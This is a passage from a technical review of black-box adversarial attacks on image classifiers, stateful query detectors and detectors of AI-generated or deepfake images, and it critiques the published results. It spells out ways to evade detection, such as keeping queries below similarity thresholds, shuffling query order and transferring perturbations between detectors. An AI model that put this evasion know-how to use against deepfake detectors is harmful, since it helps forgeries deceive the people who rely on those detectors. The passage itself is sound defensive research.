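| Square Attack and 12 gradient attacks | 88.9, 40.8 | 9.4, 99.9 | 89.2, 29.1 | 32.9, 91.3 |

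NSS scores 9.4% against Square Attack alone, which confirms that this attack caused its collapse in MEAD. The combination does not use pixels as input, so it treats a wrong answer the same way whether stripes or a gradient caused it. On rotations, NSS does better than the combination instead, as one would expect if NSS recognises resampling.

For NSS against rotations on SVHN, the table lists an AUROC of 91.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% when the detector catches 95% of attacks. These numbers can't both be right, because a detector with that false-positive rate at 95% detection must have an AUROC of at least 94.8%. The NSS results on SVHN therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

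The comparison also depends on the attacks used in training, and no single training limit was best against all three attacks. For CIFAR-10, the NSS detector in the table was trained on PGD with a limit of 0.03125. When Granese and colleagues trained it on larger perturbations, its score rose as high as 33.8% against the group of attacks that includes Square Attack, and to 93.3% against rotations. The combination for CIFAR-10 was trained on PGD at 0.125, the same limit as Square Attack. Training it at 0.03125 instead raised its score against HopSkipJump from 86.1% to 91.3%, but lowered its score against the Square Attack group from 88.9% to 69.0%. HopSkipJump's images lie on the decision boundary, so their scores probably look more like those from a weak PGD attack.

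Adding NSS as a fifth detector improved the result for rotations on CIFAR-10 to an AUROC of 87.3% and a false-positive rate of 35.4%, which is lower than the rate for NSS alone or for the other four detectors combined. Part of this gain may again come from detecting resampling.

In all of these results, the attacker ignored the detectors. Granese and colleagues also ran gradient attacks on the classifier and the detectors together. The combination held up better when each attack targeted one detector at a time than when it targeted all four. This is expected under the minimax rule, because fooling one detector achieves little if another still outputs 0.99. An attacker who knows the rule would target whichever detector currently gives the highest score.

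Granese and colleagues argue that a mixture of ordinary attacks may do as much damage as an adaptive one while needing far less information. That is true of NSS, because Square Attack already beats it so thoroughly that knowing the detector could add almost nothing. The argument is much less convincing for the combination. Against the 12 gradient attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the combination caught 95% with a false-positive rate of 8.8%, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 6.7%. By Tramèr's estimate, these figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 79.5%, and so the existence of a classifier with the same accuracy at 0.125, or about 32/255. The best classifier in his comparison reached 44% at 13/255. Unless the four small networks contain a breakthrough in robust classification, a better attack would get past them much more often.

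## Detectors that watch the sequence of queries

The detectors discussed so far judge one picture at a time. A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones, so it can interrupt a black-box attack before the attack finds an adversarial example. This is a more modest goal, since an adversarial example prepared on a copy of the model still gets through. Nobody claims that stateful detectors reject every adversarial picture within ε of a natural one, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't count against them.

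### Why the attacks leave a trace

Each Square Attack query differs from the best picture so far by one square, and HopSkipJump submits a hundred or more tiny variations of each picture it finds near the decision boundary. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that successive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together in ℓ2 distance than random pairs of natural pictures.

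Most of these queries are not adversarial examples, because the attack is still looking for one. *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that detectors developed for white-box attacks can't be used on such intermediate queries.

### The first stateful detector

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a separate history of queries for each account. A neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly altered copy. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears the history. The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if they arrived in random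 order.

The test used Boundary Attack and NES, an attack that estimates gradients. Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. The attacker still succeeds every time but has to open hundreds or thousands of accounts.

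HopSkipJump takes the attacker much less effort. Li, Shan and colleagues ran it against this detector on CIFAR-10, where half of the attacks needed at most 957 queries. The first detection came after 52 queries on average, so a typical attack would use about 18 accounts. Every attacker who continued after being detected succeeded. An attacker who knew the rule could send 50 queries from each of 20 accounts without being flagged.

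### Fingerprints that cover all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account. On CIFAR-10 it works in four steps:

1. **Round.** The detector sorts each colour value from 0 to 255 into bins 50 steps wide, which removes most tiny changes.
2. **Cut.** It writes the picture as one line of 3,072 numbers and takes every run of 20 consecutive numbers, 3,053 runs in all.
3. **Hash.** A scrambling function with a secret ingredient turns each run into a random-looking number, called a hash. Equal runs give equal hashes, and runs that differ at all give unrelated ones. The 50 highest hashes are the picture's fingerprint.
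4. **Compare.** If more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any stored fingerprint, the detector flags the query and the service refuses to answer it.

This method should need only two queries to catch a Square Attack whose update is a square 7 pixels wide. If the picture stores the three colours of each pixel side by side, the update changes seven stretches of 21 consecutive numbers. Each stretch overlaps 40 runs, so the update affects at most 280 of the 3,053 runs, or 9%, and about 45 of the 50 hashes should still match.

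The detector should take slightly longer to flag HopSkipJump, because the attack's first queries are mixtures of two photographs. Suppose the photographs differ by 64 brightness steps at a typical value. The second query of the binary search then differs from the first by 16 steps, and the gap to the nearest earlier query halves each time, to 2 steps at the fifth query and 1 at the sixth. A change of 2 steps moves a value into another bin with probability 2/50. If the values behave independently, a run of 20 stays unchanged with probability 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or 44%, which is just too low for a match. With a change of 1 step, 67% of runs stay unchanged and about 33 hashes match, so the detector flags the sixth query.

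### The threshold and false alarms

Blacklight flagged 0.0% of the benign CIFAR-10 test images with a threshold of 25 matching hashes, and 0.74% with a threshold of 15. At the lower threshold, a million benign queries a day would produce 7,400 false alarms.

Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 improved detection at only one of the four perturbation limits that Li, Shan and colleagues tested. They ran HopSkipJump 20 times at each limit. At 0.05 and 0.1, the detector already caught every attack with a threshold of 25. At 0.15, the lower threshold raised the detection rate from 55% to 70%, a difference of three attacks. At 0.2, the largest change to the picture they allowed, the detection rate was 40% with either threshold.

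False alarms also become more common as the history grows. Suppose two unrelated honest pictures have a one in ten million chance of matching. An honest query then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time when compared with 10,000 stored pictures, and 9.5% of the time when compared with a million. A false alarm rate measured on a test set of 10,000 pictures may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on a busy service.

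The size of the attacker's probes matters too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start with a simple detector that rounds d numbers and flags a query only if all d results equal those of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β, measured in rounding steps, to a picture whose values all lie in the middle of their bins. The detector catches the new query with probability

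(2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)<sup>d</sup>,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The theorem in the paper uses the probability that every number leaves its bin, although one is enough to avoid a match, so its limit on detection is much too generous.) With 3,072 numbers, the detector catches 99.8% of queries at β = 0.1, 82% at β = 0.125 and fewer than 0.1% at β = 1/6.

Real detectors are more tolerant because they accept partial matches, but Hooda and colleagues measured the same tendency in Blacklight and in PIHA, a detector that compares coarse patterns of hue. At a given detection rate, each detector raised more false alarms when the probes were larger. Larger probes also hurt the attacker, because they bias HopSkipJump's estimate of the direction.

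### Results for Square Attack and HopSkipJump

In its own tests, Blacklight first detected HopSkipJump after 6 queries on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet, close to the estimate above. It flagged 96.4% and 98.3% of the attack's queries, respectively. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both attacks against Blacklight, PIHA and their own system, QPA, in *Query Provenance Analysis*. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, so an attack's queries gradually form a connected group. It then looks for groups whose similarities add up to an unusually high total. A neural network checks the shape of these groups, because an attack tends to alternate between clusters of probes and steps forward.

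The table shows the share of attack queries flagged, followed by the average number of queries before the first detection.

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 99%, 2.0 | 96%, 2.0 | 100%, 18.0 |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 98%, 2.0 | 98%, 2.0 | 99%, 17.8 |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 95%, 4.9 | 97%, 2.3 | 89%, 19.3 |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 95%, 6.2 | 95%, 5.7 | 98%, 17.7 |

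Detecting an attack at its second query is too late if the first query succeeds. On one undefended ImageNet network, the stripes that Square Attack starts with were enough to fool the classifier on at least half of the pictures. QPA's 18 queries give such an attack more time, so a test should also report how many attacks succeed before the first detection.

Good results against these two attacks don't carry over to all related attacks. Against SurFree, a later decision-based attack, Blacklight flagged only 7% of queries on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet, while QPA flagged 81% and 99%. Against Boundary Attack on ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 95% of queries in the original test but only 3% in a later paper. Part of the reason may be that the first test used targeted attacks and the second used untargeted ones, which start from a different kind of image.

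*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) analyses how the queries change from one to the next. Its supplement explains why these changes follow recognisable patterns. In a space with thousands of dimensions, quantities computed from random vectors vary little. HopSkipJump probes of size δ, for example, are almost perpendicular to each other, so nearly every pair is about 1.41δ apart.

### Honest users who send similar pictures

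A security camera that submits a frame every second also produces long series of nearly identical pictures. Blacklight's rule would even flag two customers who upload the same popular photograph, because identical pictures have identical fingerprints. A false-alarm rate measured on distinct photographs does not account for either case.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second phase to deal with such users. The first phase collects similar queries much as Blacklight does. Once a series reaches 15 queries, the second phase takes the classifier's score for one class on each query and applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. An attacker chooses queries in response to earlier answers, so the scores should show a trend. The defender can read these scores even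 when customers receive only labels.

The test mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives the share of attack queries that were flagged, then the share of flagged queries that were benign. The second share isn't comparable with the false-positive rates above, which give the share of all benign pictures that were flagged.

| Attack | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two phases |
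|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 33% | 58%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 94%, 37% | 61%, 0% | 100%, 3% |
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 100%, 21% | 68%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 98%, 37% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 4% |

With its default settings, Blacklight raised most of its false alarms on the camera stills. Tuning removed them but let through a third to a half of the attack queries. In a separate test on series of 50 successive stills, the two-phase system raised no false alarms.

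Lee and colleagues set their thresholds using Square Attack, so the HopSkipJump results are the fairer test. But HopSkipJump's probes around one boundary image don't depend on one another's results, so their scores should look as unordered as those of the camera stills. The trend probably comes from the binary search, which falls within the first 50 queries. Fifty queries from the middle of a direction estimate would be a harder test.

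Across all five attacks tested, detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Some Square Attack runs on undefended ImageNet networks would finish in fewer queries than that.

### What changes for rotations?

None of these tests includes the rotation-translation attack, so we can only infer how well stateful detectors would catch it. The worst-of-10 version needs only ten queries, none of which depends on an earlier answer. Ten is too few for the 2019 detector, which needs 50 earlier pictures, and for the two-phase system, which needs a series of 15. It is probably too few for QPA as well.

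Blacklight can flag a second query, so the outcome depends on whether its fingerprints still match after the transformation. They should after whole-pixel shifts, because a hash doesn't depend on where in the picture its run came from. After a shift of 3 pixels sideways and 3 downwards, a CIFAR-10 picture keeps 29 rows with 68 intact runs each, or 65% of all runs, which is enough for about 32 matching hashes.

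Rotation does much more damage. A run of 20 numbers covers about seven neighbouring pixels in one row. After a 20° turn, seven neighbouring pixels in the rotated image come from a line that crosses more than two rows of the original, and interpolation mixes their values, so few runs should survive outside areas of uniform colour.

Blacklight might still match two of the rotated copies with each other. Among ten random angles between −30° and 30°, the closest two are on average 0.6° apart. Whether those two copies match depends on their shifts and on how much interpolation changes the pixel values.

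A full search of the 775-point grid should be easier to detect, since neighbouring angles differ by only 2°. If the attacker tries the angles in order, the scores may change gradually enough for the Ljung-Box test to detect a trend. Shuffling the grid would remove that trend with no disadvantage to the attacker.

The closest published evidence concerns attackers who rotate each query of another attack to disguise it. When HopSkipJump queries were rotated this way, one of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded, and Blacklight detected it. In the 2019 study, NES with rotated queries succeeded 7% of the time and triggered 198 detections on average. These attacks gave the detectors far more chances to find a match than a ten-query attack would, since a thousand queries contain 499,500 pairs and ten contain 45.

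### Adaptive attackers and the defenders' replies

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng et al., 2023) showed that attacks that adapt to these detectors' responses greatly weaken them. When Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of test, the attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

Blacklight and PIHA decide by the single closest match, so an attacker can evade them by keeping every pair of queries just below the similarity threshold. These queries are still more similar to one another than an honest user's queries are, and QPA adds up the similarities. The adaptive attacks succeeded only 4.08% of the time against QPA.

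Lee and colleagues respond by adding secret randomness to the rounding step, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn how large a change avoids a match. They also set a lower similarity threshold and rely on the second phase to remove the extra false alarms. In their test, an attacker had to change the queries so much to avoid detection that the attack failed.

Both replies are plausible, but the defenders ran these tests themselves, using an attack designed to beat earlier detectors. Someone attacking QPA would try to break up the connected groups, and someone attacking the two-phase system would try to hide the trend in the scores. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that a first adaptive attack can fail against a detector even when a better attack defeats it almost every time.

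### Storage and waiting

Storing past queries is inexpensive for these detectors. The encoder of Chen, Carlini and Wagner produces 512 bytes per picture. A customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit of Google's image service at the time, would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. Their encodings would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,600 bytes in total, so a million queries take 1.6 gigabytes.

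Search time is a greater problem. The 2019 detector takes time proportional to the length of its query history, while Blacklight looks up matching hashes directly, so its search time barely changes as it stores more.

A service still has to clear its query history from time to time, so an attacker can stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li, Shan and colleagues found that HopSkipJump would need 1,092 resets on average to succeed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, which is about three years at one reset a day.

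### Counting flagged queries separately

Query counts usually give every query the same weight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a service can slow access or close an account after flagging a query as bad. They were considering filters for harmful content, where the classifier itself flags queries, but the argument applies equally to stateful detectors. Their modified attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by factors of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by sending many more unflagged ones.

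*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) replies that ordinary queries can't be treated as free. In its example, 100 flagged queries cost the attacker 10 accounts, and a million ordinary ones cost about 400. This gives a simple price:

accounts = flagged queries / 10 + ordinary queries / 2,500.

Suppose attack A sends 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, while attack B sends 100 flagged queries and a million ordinary ones. B sends about a thousand times as many queries as A in total, but only a fifth as many flagged ones. At the rates above, A needs 50 accounts and B needs 410. A test should therefore report both counts, so that readers can apply the rates of the service they have in mind.

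Even this weight may be too low for flagged queries, because it counts the hundredth no more heavily than the first. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a service's defenders, who may then block the attacker or investigate by hand.

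## Detectors of AI-generated images under the same attacks

A synthetic-image detector is the classifier under attack, and its two labels are "real" and "synthetic". The same is true of deepfake detectors, which look for faces that a machine has generated, swapped or edited.

### What changes with two classes

The correct label for a detector of generated images depends on where the picture came from, and Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAID* that people can't reliably tell generated pictures from photographs. The limit ε on the size of the perturbation only ensures that the picture still shows the same thing, so a person can still recognize a ship.

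This matters for HopSkipJump, which can start from any real photograph. If it stops early, its output is still mostly that photograph, so the detector is hardly wrong to label it "real". *MixedTruth* (2026) measured a similar effect on a detector of synthetic audio. With 100 queries, HopSkipJump reached the desired label for nearly every recording, but only 0.13% of the results met the study's conditions for a valid attack.

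Square Attack needs a small change. If p is the probability that the detector gives to "synthetic", the margin loss for a synthetic picture is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which becomes negative when p falls below 0.5. Many detectors use a different threshold τ. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, therefore use

m = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ)),

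which becomes negative exactly when the label changes. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the attack has lowered p to 0.3. The ordinary margin loss is −0.4, so the attack would stop and count a success, although the detector still labels the picture synthetic. The adjusted margin is 0.54, so the attack continues.

One of AutoAttack's four attacks does not work on a two-class detector, because it uses the DLR loss, which requires a third-highest score, and such a detector has only two scores. Mamede and colleagues ran the other three attacks.

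HopSkipJump needs no adjustment because it uses only the detector's verdict, which already reflects the threshold. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) calls this label-only setting the most difficult for an attacker but also the most practical.

### How good scores can hide missed fakes

A detector can discredit an honest photographer by labelling a real photograph synthetic, or let a forgery through by labelling a synthetic image real. Most attackers want to cause only one of these errors, and a single accuracy figure can obscure how often it occurs.

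Suppose a website receives 9,500 real pictures and 500 synthetic ones. Someone then perturbs all the synthetic pictures and leaves the real ones alone.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures labelled correctly | 9,310 of 9,500 | 9,310 of 9,500 |
| Synthetic pictures labelled correctly | 475 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 97.85% | 93.20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 96.5% | 50.0% |

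Accuracy falls by less than five points, although the detector now misses 98% of the fakes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake images, drops to about what guessing would give.

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that, even without an attack, one detector, C2-CLIP, labelled 949 of 1,000 fakes as real, while it labelled most authentic pictures correctly. The paper proposes two thresholds, one to limit false accusations and one to limit how many perturbed fakes are accepted.

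AUROC can hide the collapse as well. Suppose every real picture has a p below 0.3 and Square Attack lowers the p of every synthetic one to 0.49. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then classifies all the synthetic pictures as real, but the AUROC is still 100% because each has a higher p than every real picture. The defender could lower the threshold to 0.4, but an attacker who knew this would lower p to 0.39. As with adversarial-example detectors, a test should fix the threshold in advance, but here it should also report separate error rates for real and synthetic pictures.

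Blurring causes a milder version of this in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026). On blurred images, the detector Corvi2023 had an AUROC of 94.4%, and 99.1% of the images it flagged were fake, but it caught only 54.1% of the fakes. The study describes such corruptions as largely handled, which is too generous given that the detector missed almost half of the fakes.

### Square Attack on four detectors

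Carlini and Farid's *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) showed that small perturbations could defeat detectors of AI-generated images. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, the attacks reduced one detector's AUROC from 95% to 0.05% when the attacker had access to its weights, and to 22% otherwise.

*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent results for Square Attack. It reports attacks on four detectors with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but doesn't state the query budget. CNNSpot learns from whole images, and UnivFD uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. FreqNet uses fine detail, and NPR uses relations between neighbouring pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ProGAN data, which come from one generator, and the GenImage data, which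 come from eight.

| Detector | ProGAN, no attack | ProGAN, Square Attack | GenImage, no attack | GenImage, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.89 | 0.20 | 95.49 | 0.94 |
| UnivFD | 98.76 | 0.04 | 91.79 | 0.00 |
| FreqNet | 95.78 | 1.13 | 95.83 | 0.78 |
| NPR | 95.68 | 0.05 | 95.44 | 0.83 |

Accuracy on a balanced set can fall this close to zero only if the attack also changes real images. If it had changed only the synthetic ones, accuracy would have stayed near 50% because the real half would have been untouched.

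PGD left at most 0.29% accuracy on any of these detectors, so gradient masking doesn't explain their good results on untouched images. They have no robustness at this perturbation limit, and an attacker can exploit that using only their output scores. Without the query budget, we can't tell how quickly.

FAB left FreqNet's accuracy on ProGAN unchanged at 95.78%. A tester who relied on FAB would have concluded that FreqNet is robust, even though Square Attack reduces its accuracy to 1.13%.

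### HopSkipJump on pictures from diffusion models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested HopSkipJump on detectors of synthetic images. The best evidence comes from *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022), which used pictures of bedrooms from a diffusion model, a generator that starts with noise and removes it step by step. Each attack had 50,000 queries per picture and could change the picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 10, which at 224×224 pixels is a typical change of 6.6 brightness steps out of 255.

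The table shows the share of 100 synthetic images that each attack caused a detector to label "real". Average precision measures how well a detector ranks synthetic images above real ones when it is not under attack.

| Detector | Average precision, no attack | HopSkipJump | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet, three networks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD, three networks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
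| ARDD-AT, adversarially trained | 100% | 23% | 91% |
| D4 with one network | 98% | 11% | 93% |
| D4 with four networks | 93% | 3% | 28% |

ARDD-AT and the single-network D4 look fairly robust when tested only with HopSkipJump. SurFree uses the same verdicts and has the same budget, but it succeeds on more than 90% of pictures against both detectors. Withstanding HopSkipJump is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

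The result also depends on the generator. Against the single-network version of D4, HopSkipJump succeeded on 87% of images from PNDM, another diffusion model. Against the four-network version, it succeeded on none.

D4 splits a picture into its spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and gives each of four adversarially trained networks a different share. Traces of generation are spread over many frequencies, so each network can still detect some. If the system labels a picture synthetic whenever at least one network does, an attacker has to fool all four at once.

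Hooda and colleagues estimate how much harder this is. Treat a network's loss as linear, with gradient g, and suppose that the attacker must raise it by γ. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, at most ε²‖g‖²/γ² mutually perpendicular directions fool a single network. For n similar networks that share no frequencies, the number that fools all of them is

ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²).

With four networks, a quarter as many directions remain. The attacker has to divide one perturbation budget among four separate sets of frequencies.

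On unaltered pictures, the four-network version has an average precision of 93%, compared with 98% for one network. Its average precision drops to between 59% and 79% on pictures from five generators that were not represented in its training data.

### Perturbations prepared on other detectors

An attacker can also prepare a perturbation on one detector and try it on another. Eddoubi and colleagues built a benchmark this way, with 24,000 pictures, three attacks and three ℓ∞ limits. In one experiment, they used PGD to attack six detectors at once and tested the perturbed pictures on a seventh. At an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, CNNSpot's AUROC fell from 99% to 26% and UnivFD's from 95% to 12%. Saving the pictures as ordinary image files hardly weakened the attack, at least for the finished benchmark.

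They stress that failing the benchmark shows a detector isn't robust, but a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

Mamede and colleagues tested how much the choice of source detector matters. They trained 60 deepfake detectors that differed in network design, pretraining and data. Against each detector, they perturbed 2,000 deepfakes with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using the shortened AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack. AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of correctly detected deepfakes when the source detector was also the one tested. They do not report a separate result for its Square Attack component.

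Keeping a detector secret does not necessarily make it safe. AutoAttack's pictures fooled other detectors only 7.21% of the time on average, but each target had 59 possible source detectors and two attacks, which gave 118 perturbed versions of each picture. At least one version fooled the target on 96.37% of deepfakes on average. The figure was still 64.48% after excluding source detectors with the target's network design or its complete set of training fakes.

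An attacker would need the target's verdicts to find out which version works, so these figures are upper bounds for someone without them. Someone who has them would use 118 queries, far fewer than HopSkipJump's 50,000.

### Why resizing and rotation can disturb traces of generation

Many generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which leaves regular patterns between neighbouring pixels. The simplest way to enlarge a row is to repeat every value:

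10, 10, 30, 30, 60, 60, 20, 20

The differences between neighbours are 0, 20, 0, 30, 0, −40 and 0. Photographs rarely have a zero at every second place, so a detector could use this pattern. Now shift the row by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation, which replaces each pair of neighbours with its average:

10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 40, 20

The differences are now 10, 10, 15, 15, −20 and −20. The zeros are gone, but each difference now appears twice in a row. Averaging the original row down to half its length gives 10, 30, 60 and 20, which removes the repetition altogether.

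Real generators process the enlarged grid further, so their traces are less obvious, but the same thing can happen to them. In *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, Choi, Lee and Lee (2025) note that differences between neighbouring pixels are highly sensitive to resizing. For this reason, Eddoubi and colleagues cropped their pictures instead of resizing them.

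Shifting a generated image by whole pixels moves the pattern of interpolated pixels without changing it. Rotating the image moves each part by a different fraction of a pixel, so the pattern may survive in some places and fade in others. A detector might also mistake an enlarged photograph for a generated image, because enlarging a photograph adds interpolated pixels too.

Resizing affects some detectors much more than others. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared five detectors without retraining them or changing their decision rules. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 sets of images.

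| Detector | Original size | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.70 | 71.51 | 71.20 |
| DRCT | 73.40 | 72.69 | 63.08 |
| DDA | 85.00 | 82.17 | 75.42 |
| GAPL | 91.30 | 92.99 | 92.65 |
| CuRe | 92.80 | 92.88 | 92.22 |

DRCT and DDA lose about ten points when images are shrunk to half size, while GAPL and CuRe, the study's own detector, barely change. GAPL isn't robust to all resizing, however. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which used different images, its accuracy fell to 88.2% when the images were enlarged to twice their size.

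*RA-Det* (2026) reports that blur and JPEG compression reduced accuracy more for detectors that rely on local pixel patterns than for one that relies on CLIP features. But CLIP features don't protect a detector against an attacker, since Square Attack reduced the accuracy of UnivFD, which uses them, to almost zero.

### Ordinary processing and a search for the worst case

Resizing tests apply the same change to every picture regardless of the detector's answer, whereas an attacker tries many changes and keeps the one that works. To measure how much this search matters for perturbations, Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attack with random noise within the same ℓ∞ limits. Depending on the limit, the noise reduced AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9% of its original value, while the attack reduced it by 64.8% to 86.8%, so most of the reduction came from the search.

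No published study seems to have searched for the worst combination of rotation and shift against a detector of AI-generated images, or even to have measured the effect of small random rotations and shifts on their own.

Two studies used rotations but did not search for ones that fool a detector. In their Carlini-Wagner attack, Mamede and colleagues averaged over random rotations of up to 3°, shifts of up to 3% and slight changes of size and noise, which makes a pixel perturbation more likely to keep working after such changes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) added rotated pictures to the training data, which brought limited gains and sometimes losses elsewhere.

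A detector could be much less accurate under the worst rotation than under a random one, as were the classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. A useful test would apply one random transformation to each synthetic picture, then search the full grid over the same range for the worst one. It should also rotate and shift real photographs to measure how often the detector labels them AI-generated.

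### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training, the usual defence for classifiers, often failed outright in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It reduced CNNSpot's accuracy on unattacked ProGAN images from 99.89% to 50.63%, about the same as random guessing. The training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a detector that assigns each label a probability of one half. Training with smaller perturbations didn't help.

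UnivFD trained with the TRADES method had 95.49% accuracy on unaltered images but only 0.39% under Square Attack. Replacing its CLIP network with an adversarially trained one lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.76% to 80.96%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was still only about 2%.

The adversarially trained detectors in Hooda and colleagues' main test avoided this collapse, keeping an average precision of at least 93%, though on a narrower range of pictures. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) also found that adversarial training made five deepfake detectors more robust on data like their training data, but that some forms of it made them less robust on another dataset. They did not test any of the three attacks discussed here.

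Zhang and colleagues instead propose TRIM, which needs no training. It relies on a convenient feature of two-class problems, which is that knowing a label is wrong reveals the right one. TRIM first computes the entropy of the detector's output,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy of a detector's output is 0 when one label has probability 1, and 0.69 when both labels are equally likely. Square Attack often leaves images near the decision boundary, where entropy is high, while strong gradient attacks tend to produce extremely low entropy. TRIM reverses the label if the entropy is outside a normal range. Otherwise, it compares the detector's outputs for the image and a randomly altered copy, and reverses the label if they differ too much.

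With TRIM, NPR's accuracy under Square Attack on the ProGAN data rose from 0.05% to 99.38%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.68% to 92.22%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under an attack aimed at the defended system can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. The 99.38% therefore can't come from such an attack.

TRIM may even make attacks easier. For CNNSpot, the upper entropy limit is 0.1, so TRIM reverses the label whenever p is between about 2% and 98%. If an attacker lowers p for a synthetic picture from 99.9% to 90%, CNNSpot still labels it synthetic, but the entropy rises to 0.33 and TRIM changes the label to "real". HopSkipJump uses only the final verdict, so it would search for this new boundary even if the attacker didn't know about TRIM.

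Zhang and colleagues ran two tests that they call adaptive, PGD with a limit of 1/255 and a Carlini-Wagner attack with no confidence margin. TRIM's average accuracy over the two was between 58% and 91%, depending on the detector and data. Neither attack targeted TRIM's final verdict.
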